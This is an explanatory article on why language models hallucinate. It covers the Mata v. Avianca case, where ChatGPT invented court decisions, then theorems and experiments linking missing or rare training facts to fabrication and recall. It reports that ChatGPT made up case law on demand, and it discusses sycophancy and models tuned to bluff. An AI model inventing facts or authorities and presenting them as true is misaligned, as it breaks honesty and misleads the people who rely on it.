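# AI hallucination as a foreseeable engineering failure: sparse training data and the risk of fabrication on complex or novel questions

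## Hallucination, sparse training data and what "foreseeable" can mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by estimating what is likely to come next, based on a very large body of existing writing. Their output is fluent and often right, but occasionally includes false or wholly invented statements in the same tone as the rest. These are usually called hallucinations, a word that suggests a random lapse. Some researchers argue instead that fabrications result from how engineers build these systems, and that people can predict where they will occur, namely where training data are sparse and the question is hard or new.

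### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example comes from a personal-injury suit in New York. Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador in August 2019. He sued the airline, Avianca, in February 2022. Avianca moved to dismiss the suit because the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," this period.

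Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine. Judge P. Kevin Castel reviewed the log of prompts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). The first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy pauses the limit, rather than asking whether it does. The reply described the Convention and the bankruptcy stay in broad terms, with a caveat that the answer depends on the country of the lawsuit, and then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit. It cited no cases. Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

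The brief's lead case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Its docket number and its place in the printed reports belong to other cases. The text opens with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switches without explanation to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board. It also cites decisions that do not exist, two of which combine a real case's name and volume number with the wrong series of reports. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court case in volume 516 of one series, but *Varghese* places it in volume 516 of another. *In re BDC 56 LLC*, a real case in volume 330 of one series, also appears in volume 330 of a different one.

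The lawyers filed all this and then stood by it for weeks. The legal news site Above the Law reported that the case ended in a $5,000 fine, letters of confession to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions, and the dismissal of Mata's suit. Many more cases followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court documents containing AI hallucinations. It held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to a June report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By November the count of decisions had passed 2,000, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

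### The claim

In March 2026 Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, took *Mata* as the leading example of a general pattern. They argue that a deterministic mechanism inside the model can flip its output from reliable to fabricated "at a calculable step", which makes AI falsehoods "a foreseeable engineering risk" rather than a "random, unpredictable glitch". On their account, a "novel, complex, or unsettled question" triggers the flip by taking the model into "a region where training data is sparse", so the tool fails "exactly when the lawyer's need is greatest". Two of the four co-authors, Frank Huo and Neil Johnson, had published the underlying mathematical model a year earlier.

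The paper is more careful in places than its slogan. It calls its model an intentional simplification and says that the mechanism "partially" governs fabrication. But it asserts its claim about sparse data without measuring the data. Restrepo and colleagues label one kind of prompt content "anomalous" and assign it a set of numbers; they do not count how many training texts discuss tolling under the Montreal Convention or any other topic. *Mata* does not supply the missing evidence either. Schwartz's question was unsettled, but he also demanded authorities for one side of it, and Avianca's lawyers told the court that Mata had cited no existing authority for the proposition. A demand for cases that may not exist invites invention, however much a language model has read about the surrounding law. Nobody can tell from this one record how much of the failure came from thin data and how much from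 the loaded request.

"Novel, complex, or unsettled" also groups together properties that don't always occur together. Stephen Embry, a lawyer who discussed the paper in Above the Law's *Understanding AI Hallucinations*, says that he cannot vouch for the mathematics but that the conclusion fits his experience. He once asked a chatbot about a famous painter and got good information, but when he asked about an obscure painter of the same school, it made up a name. It also told him the right subway stop for an airport bus, then gave him the wrong one when he asked for the best route from his hotel. The question about the obscure painter was simple but depended on a rare fact, while the route had to be worked out from several ordinary facts. It isn't obvious that both errors have the same cause.

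### How a model comes to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is how *Varghese* was produced. This process doesn't look anything up unless someone has attached a search tool.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, engineers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous corpus. Later tuning turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, often using human ratings of its replies. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* identifies sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, as one side effect of tuning. This tendency is relevant to Schwartz's opening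 prompt.

Pretraining also tends to make a model calibrated, at least in a weak sense. Of the claims to which a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability, about 70% are true. Calibration doesn't prevent false statements, however. A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over the year, but any date it picks has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

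The model should have abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying that it did not know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would be useless. Hallucination can therefore be foreseeable and still avoidable, and an error rate means little without knowing how abstentions were counted.

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In the *Mata* log, ChatGPT's remark that the answer depends on the country of the lawsuit was a hallucination, since courts have generally held that the Convention aims at a uniform rule. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a case, a paper, a date or a person. The remark invented nothing, but *Varghese* is a clear example of a fabrication. Alansari and Luqman's survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) makes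 a similar distinction with simpler examples. Naming the wrong city as the capital of Saudi Arabia contradicts a known fact, while reporting that a Sarah Collins travelled to Mars makes one up. The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) likewise separates failing to recall a fact from introducing an entity with no basis in the world.

A wrong answer is not always a hallucination. Under the labelling rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, a mistaken reply that admits uncertainty counts as an error but not a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact. Automatic grading can also mark a correct reply as wrong. Many tests compare replies with a list of accepted answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that the list may omit a valid variant. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that every evaluation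 should state its reference "world", meaning what it treats as true, since a summary can be factually correct and still contradict the document it summarises.

### What a "sparse region" could be

Training data is sparse across nearly the whole space of possible texts, not just around unusual questions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings 20 tokens long. A corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the strings any corpus could contain. Almost any question of some length is therefore new to the model word for word. Models answer many such questions correctly, so the novelty of a question's wording predicts very little about whether the answer will be correct.

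It matters whether the model can generalize from nearby texts, so "nearby" needs a definition. The model represents a passage as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space that can have thousands of dimensions. Data cannot fill such a space. If each axis is cut into ten parts, two dimensions give 100 cells and a hundred dimensions give 10¹⁰⁰. If the points were scattered at random, any point's nearest and farthest neighbours would also be almost the same distance away. Real text isn't scattered at random, which is why language models work at all, but "far from the training data" still has no meaning until someone picks a measure of distance. Schwartz's question is close to a large body of writing on the Montreal Convention, limitation periods and bankruptcy, but there is little to read on where these topics overlap.

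Researchers who study "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, have the same problem. *OODBench* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, calls the boundary "ill-defined" for systems trained on open-ended data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by using a case small enough to control. It trains a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories with practically no spelling mistakes, then gives it stories with typos in a chosen share of the words. In this setup the researchers know what the training data lacked, which nobody outside OpenAI can say about ChatGPT.

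A model can fail at a familiar task when some detail around it changes. One test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a task about price tags and replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't affect the right answer. Changes of this sort lowered accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that goals, ways of interacting and scoring rules can shift as well as inputs, and a count of training texts would miss all of those shifts.

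So researchers use proxies they can measure. The most direct is how often a fact appears in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays, many of which appear once or never in a corpus, with country capitals, which appear very often and which models rarely get wrong. But frequency has limits as an explanation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which first tied hallucination to facts seen once, noted that its statistical analysis gave no reason to expect invented references to books and articles, since real publications tend to appear more than once. The same is largely true of court decisions that other courts cite.

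When the training corpus is secret, an entity's popularity, measured for instance by visits to its Wikipedia page, can stand in for how often it appears in the corpus. This measure is easy to obtain and suits Embry's two painters. But a fact about a popular entity can still be obscure. The name of a famous painter's landlord, for example, may be as obscure as anything in the archive.

If the corpus is searchable, one can also check whether a phrase occurs in it. An exact search misses paraphrases and doesn't distinguish a mention from an endorsement. The fabricated case "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" now appears in the court's order, so a search of a recent corpus would count the case as covered.

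The last stand-in is how probable the model finds a text. The standard measure is perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

so that a text full of surprises scores high. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that shifts in language, domain or task can raise perplexity and lower accuracy together, which is some support for using the one as a sign of the other. For fabricated citations the sign may well point the wrong way. Charlotin told AFP, in the report that The Straits Times carried, that legal citations always have the same format, which makes it easy for a model to follow the template and generate fake ones. The template is among the best-covered things in the corpus. A fake that follows it perfectly could look more ordinary than a real case with an odd name.

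### Three things one might predict

"Foreseeable" can mean that we can predict the overall error rate, which questions will go wrong, or when in an answer fabrication will begin. Each claim needs its own evidence, and showing that a model is deterministic doesn't establish any of them, though Restrepo and colleagues move from "deterministic" to "foreseeable" almost immediately. A roulette wheel obeys the laws of mechanics, yet neither the players nor the casino can predict where the ball will land on a given spin, even though the casino can forecast its yearly takings fairly well.

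Forecasting the overall hallucination rate is like forecasting a casino's winnings over many bets. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Researchers can test this kind of claim by measuring error rates over large sets of questions and checking whether they change as predicted. If they do, the forecast would justify a general warning to users, but it would not identify which answers are wrong.

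That requires predicting which questions will fail, and a forecaster who can predict the error rate may not be able to do this. Suppose a model will get 200 of 1,000 birthday questions wrong. A forecaster could predict that number exactly and still do no better than chance at picking out the 200. The ability to pick them out is called discrimination. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* frames its problem this way, as predicting whether the model will answer correctly. Embry's practical advice also depends on discrimination. He reads the paper as support for a sliding scale, with lighter checks on well-known matters and heavier ones on novel questions. If the ranking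 behind that scale is poor, lawyers will miss fabrications in the answers they check lightly.

Predicting the moment within an answer when fabrication begins is the most ambitious goal, and it is what "a calculable step" refers to. Restrepo and colleagues simulate a brief in which one prompt contains both the facts and the request for case law, and the model produces six units of sound legal analysis before it invents a case. In *Mata*, by Castel's account, the first answer cited no cases, and the fake ones came in reply to later prompts that demanded them. The simulation therefore does not reproduce the event it takes its facts from. Even if it did, it could not confirm the prediction, because its numbers are chosen by hand. To confirm it, researchers would have to compute the step for a real model before it answers, then compare that step with the place where the first false statement appears.

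## Facts seen once in training and the minimum error rate they imply

The best-developed argument that sparse training data lead to fabrication concerns facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can only guess if the date was not in its training data. But a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written that down, and there is no statistical reason for it to get such "systematic" facts wrong.

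Most arbitrary facts are more mundane than birthdays, such as the paper's example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones, because there are far more lunches one could describe than lunches people ate. How often a model should be expected to make errors depends on how many such facts are missing from its training data, and that number can be estimated from the data themselves.

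### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone draws *n* statements of fact at random from everything people write, repeats included. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will state a fact not yet in the sample. A method that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, uses symmetry to estimate this probability, even though it concerns facts that nobody has drawn.

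Add the next draw to the pile, which makes *n* + 1. That last draw is new exactly when its fact occurs once in the whole pile. The draws came in random order, so the last one is no more likely to be a one-off than the first or the fiftieth. Its chance of being a one-off therefore equals the share of one-offs one would expect in the pile. Taking a single draw away barely changes that share, so

missing mass ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / *n*.

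The right-hand side is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. If 2,000 facts in a sample of 10,000 occur once, the rate is 20%, so about 20% of the probability lies on facts missing from the sample. The estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. With Kalai and Vempala's constants and better than 99% confidence, the true missing mass could be up to about six percentage points below the estimate for a sample of 10,000, and up to about 0.6 points below it for a sample of a million.

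The missing-mass estimate divides the number of facts seen once by the number of mentions, which is easy to confuse with the number of distinct facts. If the 10,000 mentions consist of 2,000 facts that occur once and 500 well-known facts that occur 16 times each, then 80% of the 2,500 distinct facts occur once, but the missing mass is still about 20%. Kalai and colleagues make this mistake easy with their illustration about 20% of birthday facts, although their formal definition divides by the number of training examples. The 20% also assumes that questions about people come up as often as those people do in the training data, where famous people count many times over. Someone who asked once about each person in the country would run into unseen birthdays far more often.

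The facts seen once in training are used only to estimate how much lies outside the training sample. A model could in principle recall every one of these facts, so the estimate does not imply that it gets them wrong.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

To get from missing facts to false statements, Kalai and Vempala make the setting as favourable to the model as they can. Every training document is true and states at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt that might mislead it. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

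*g*(H) ≥ MF − Mis(*g*, *p*) − 3*e*⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / *n*).

The terms are as follows.

- *g*(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- MF is the singleton rate of the training sample.
- Mis(*g*, *p*) is the miscalibration of the model's distribution *g* against the real distribution *p*.
- *s* measures how rare true statements are among plausible ones: there are at most *e*⁻ˢ facts for each falsehood.
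- *n* is the number of training documents, and δ is the chance one accepts that the bound fails.

A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability, say one in a million, also appear in real text with that probability on average, and if the same holds at every other level. The probabilities of individual statements can be far off as long as the errors cancel within each group. Mis(*g*, *p*) is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make it calibrated. Kalai and Vempala apply the test to pieces of information rather than to tokens, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word and still produced gibberish.

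If 20% of real statements are absent from the training sample, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements outside that sample. The vast majority of these are false, and the theorem assumes that nothing in the training data helps to identify the true ones. So nearly all of that 20% falls on falsehoods.

At 99% confidence, the theorem's rarity correction is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. For lunches, which have countless false combinations, it is close to zero. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 300/364, or 0.82, which would cancel any singleton rate below 82%. This first form of the theorem is therefore of little use for birthdays.

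Where the corrections are small, though, nobody can raise the bound by much. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorises the training facts. It outputs random unseen statements at a rate equal to the singleton rate, and random memorised ones the rest of the time. This program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. It would be useless as a chatbot, but it shows that no substantially higher minimum can hold for calibrated models in general.

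The bound also applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunch state something that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Books, articles and often-cited court decisions seldom appear just once, so their minimum error rate should be low, and the theorem doesn't explain a fabrication like *Varghese*. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references have another cause, limited capacity, because a model's weights have to store a great deal besides titles.

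### From writing statements to judging them

Two years later Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, derived the result from something more general. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and they make this precise with a yes-or-no test. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Then

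generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − gap.

The gap, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their total probability in real text.

The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all possible errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of its output. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a fifth of real text. If the gap is small, rejected statements must also make up about a fifth of the model's output. Rejected valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, so nearly all of that fifth consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test counts for only half of the misclassification rate.

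The gap should be small after pretraining. If it weren't zero, multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by the same constant and then rescaling would produce a model that predicts the training text better. Pretraining optimizes for better prediction, so it should already have made this adjustment if the model is flexible enough to allow it.

Sparse data is only one of several causes of error that the reduction covers. A model that predicts each word from the previous two can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles it appears earlier in the sentence than those two words. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model must err at least half the time on a pair of such sentences, however much text it is trained on. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1,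 which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. If the two had similar training data, as the paper assumes, the failure came from the model and not from a shortage of examples.

For arbitrary facts the 2025 paper adds prompts and allows the reply "I don't know". A singleton is now a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once in *N* training examples, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With probability at least 99%,

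error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − gap,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays 2/|E| is 2/364, about half a percentage point, which repairs the weakness of the first theorem. The price is a larger allowance for small samples. The table takes a singleton rate of 20% and a gap of zero.

| Training examples about birthdays | Allowance for sample size | Minimum error rate |
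|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18% |

The worked example of 10,000 facts illustrates the estimate of missing mass, but it is too small for the theorem to guarantee any errors. At 100 million examples the result is tight, because the paper also gives a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

### Experiments with controlled data

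Testing this requires knowing exactly how often each fact occurs in training, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own training data for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. For their simplest models, each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew the number of times each fact was repeated from heavy-tailed distributions, which they could adjust to set the singleton rate anywhere from near zero to near 100%. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 rows and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. These models hallucinate by combining parts of different rows, for example by pairing one film with another film's director.

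Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%, which is the direction the theory implies. A perfectly calibrated model would have reached nearly 100% at the highest singleton rate, but these models hallucinated less because they became less calibrated as singletons grew more common. Using the singleton rate as a forecast would therefore have overestimated hallucination by a factor of two at that point. Miao and Kearns don't treat the bound as a formula for the actual rate, because they found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

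They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, college and employer. Again, the models hallucinated less when a smaller share of the facts appeared only once in the data, and they also learned faster. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites this work as showing that novelty in the training set drives hallucination as the theory predicts. That is a fair reading for small models and synthetic facts. The published article also lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, so more independent confirmation would be welcome, preferably with larger models and facts not generated from templates.

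### Ways around the bound

Every version of the bound subtracts a term for miscalibration, so some miscalibrated models can have error rates below the minimum for a calibrated model. The simplest example is a model that always replies "I don't know". Its miscalibration term in the 2025 theorem equals the share of training examples that do give an answer. That share is at least as large as the singleton rate, so the minimum error rate falls to zero. A calibrated model can also abstain, but only about as often as the writers of its training text did, and people seldom write down that they don't know a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

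Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a table of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know." Developers also tune chatbots after pretraining, which can make them less calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. That test measures a simpler kind of calibration than the theorem uses. Kalai and Vempala concede that the theorem's version is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models, so nobody can put the right calibration figure into the formula for a commercial chatbot. Whether tuning teaches a model to abstain or to bluff depends partly on how developers score its answers, since many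 tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Miscalibration can also reduce hallucination in a model that never abstains. Miao and Kearns deliberately made some of their models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In some bigram models, adding an extra count for 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination. They trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The singleton rate in that training set was 27.65%. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions, such as a person's birthday, stayed about the same. They think repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned well, so the model less often generates statements from the region where true and false ones look alike.

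The 40% figure has not carried over to GPT-2, which, like today's chatbots, predicts each token only from those before it. In GPT-2, repeating facts late in training made hallucination worse, repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%, and doing both had little or no effect. Even in T5, where the method worked, the treated model's accuracy on direct questions levelled off, while the model that received no repetition kept improving. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start to bring up the repeated facts unprompted. The experiment is still relevant because engineers usually delete duplicates from training corpora, which turns repeated facts into singletons.

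Retrieval also lowers the minimum error rate, by reducing the misclassification rate. The inequality from the yes-or-no test still holds for a model with a search tool, but a document that states the birthday lets the model tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala note that their argument gives no reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because software could in principle check the answer against the text. Retrieval only helps if someone has written the fact down and the search finds it.

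Is giving up calibration enough by itself? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it isn't. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. Any hallucinating model must innovate, since in this setting all the training data are true. Their contribution is the converse. Let *K* be the largest number of facts the world could contain and |U| the number of possible statements that the training data lack. With probability at least 1 − δ,

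hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ|U|)).

If there is at most one fact for every million unseen statements, then at 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This bound doesn't depend on calibration, so overconfidence in new statements wouldn't lower it. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, since it then makes no new claims, or reduce them by relying on well-learned facts, since it then makes fewer.

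The original theorem left open the possibility that enough data would remove the problem, because under its weaker set of assumptions it has an error term that grows with the size of the corpus. Das and Srivastava rule this out by removing that dependence without adding an assumption. When they translate their result back into missing mass, however, the guaranteed minimum rate becomes very low, because they have to divide the missing mass by *K* + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed rate is at most two in ten million.

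The 99.99% figure depends mostly on two of the paper's assumptions: that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that a statement is true only if the source of the training data could have produced it. Under the second assumption, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote a sentence that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct sum. Real models often say new things that are true, because much of what they say is systematic. So the theorem is persuasive for facts like birthdays and lunches but doesn't apply to conclusions that a model reasons out. In the paper's experiment with word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. This doesn't settle how far the theorem extends, because the human and machine judges decided whether each text could pass for a review, not whether it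 was true.

### A rate for a class of facts

These theorems only partly support a forecast of the overall error rate, because they give a minimum. A model can err much more often than that because of poor design, errors in its training data or a misleading prompt. Computing even the minimum requires the training corpus and a way to count the facts in it, which the developer has and the user doesn't.

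The theorems also don't identify which answers are false. In the example of 10,000 facts, the missing 20% are facts that nobody has drawn, so no list of them exists. Checking whether a particular person's birthday occurs in the corpus might be informative, but it is a different measurement from the one in the theorem. Experiments are needed to find out how well models recall facts that do occur, whether once or many times.

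### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) takes a separate approach, using computability theory, and reaches a conclusion that sounds stronger. It adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper lists every possible language model as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and every possible input as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to *s*₀ as something other than what *h*₀ outputs, the correct answer to *s*₁ as something other than what *h*₁ outputs, and so on, so that every model is wrong about at least one input.

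*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument and extends it to infinitely many errors per model. However, the printed proof contradicts each model only once, because it picks the model to contradict at input *k* by taking the remainder of *k* divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*. Going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix this mistake, because each model would then recur infinitely often.

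They also give a version based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on it, one could solve the problem by storing the corrections in a table and using the model for every program not listed there. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. But the theorem only considers models that output yes or no. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which has a similar proof, describes the model as forced to "guess or refuse" and counts both as hallucination, although a refusal states nothing false. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reasonably objects that "I don't know" differs from the true answer but isn't simply wrong.

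A model can also make infinitely many errors that are too rare to notice. For example, a model that failed on all questions longer than a million words, and only on those, would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ever ask one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves more generally that, although every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, the probability of encountering one can be made as small as one likes, given good enough data and suitable algorithms.

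An engineer needs to know how often a system will fail and on what kind of question, but can't learn either from the diagonal argument. Its "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models on the list, and its conclusion holds whatever the training data contain, so it can't explain why a model would do worse on an obscure painter than on a famous one.

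## How often a fact appears in training and whether the model can recall it

The singleton theorems do not determine how well a model recalls facts that are in its training data. Two teams measured this independently in 2022, one by counting documents and the other by counting web page visits.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took factual questions from two standard collections and counted the training documents from which a model could have learned each answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Their software, which recognises names of people, places and things, took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. They could search the training data because the developers of the main models they tested, the BLOOM and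 GPT-Neo families, had published it.

The count of relevant documents is rough. When the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. So a question with ten "relevant documents" might have three that state the answer. Accuracy still rose strongly with the count. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

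Counting the two names together was important. Across all questions, separate counts for each name, such as Dante or Florence, also correlated with accuracy. But among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the separate counts did not predict accuracy.

Models may do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people, unlike the models, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But those people had the Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows that the questions were easy to understand and doesn't test how easy the answers were to remember.

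A retraining experiment gives better evidence of causation. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus, so those documents had helped cause the first model's success. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few relevant documents, so those few had taught the first model very little.

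### Popularity as a substitute

Few users can search a training corpus, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, looked for a way to predict from the question alone whether a model would recall the answer. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to generate PopQA, a still widely used set of about 14,000 questions. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The researchers measured the popularity of each question's subject by monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

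The best of their ten models, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. Some of that 19% was probably guesswork. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and hardly varied with popularity, and Mallen and colleagues think the models were using clues in the names. For GPT-3, the correlation between log popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4, so popularity accounted for about a sixth of the variation in which questions it got right. Average accuracy clearly rose with popularity, but a prediction about a single answer based only on popularity would often be wrong.

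The two teams disagreed about whether larger models would help. On the least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, barely below GPT-3, and Mallen and colleagues concluded that size mostly improves recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, but these were so slow that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. They didn't expect much from more data either. The same facts tended to be well or poorly covered in all five corpora they compared, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so combining corpora mostly adds more about what is already common.

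### What larger models changed

Bojie Li of Pine AI has for some years asked each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at his old university in China whose challenges have eccentric titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented the challenge names. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from consecutive years.

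Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that nobody can deduce, such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. After controlling for size, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones. Better training methods have let small models catch up with older, larger ones at reasoning, but apparently not at remembering obscure facts.

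The largest models can now recall many rare facts. On the second-hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, against 44% for GPT-5 and 32% for OpenAI's earlier o1. On the hardest tier, the best models scored only 22 to 28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky or half-informed guesses. Scale has therefore extended recall to rarer facts than the 2022 results led people to expect, but recall still fails when facts are rare enough.

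Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them, so a tier reflects how hard its questions are for models, not a count of documents. He scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which he attributes mostly to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge. The test therefore measures recall, and subtracting a score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate.

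### How many repetitions it takes

Counting documents on the open web can't show how much each repetition of a fact helps a model recall it, because the facts differ in too many other ways. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem by inventing people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained the models only on these facts.

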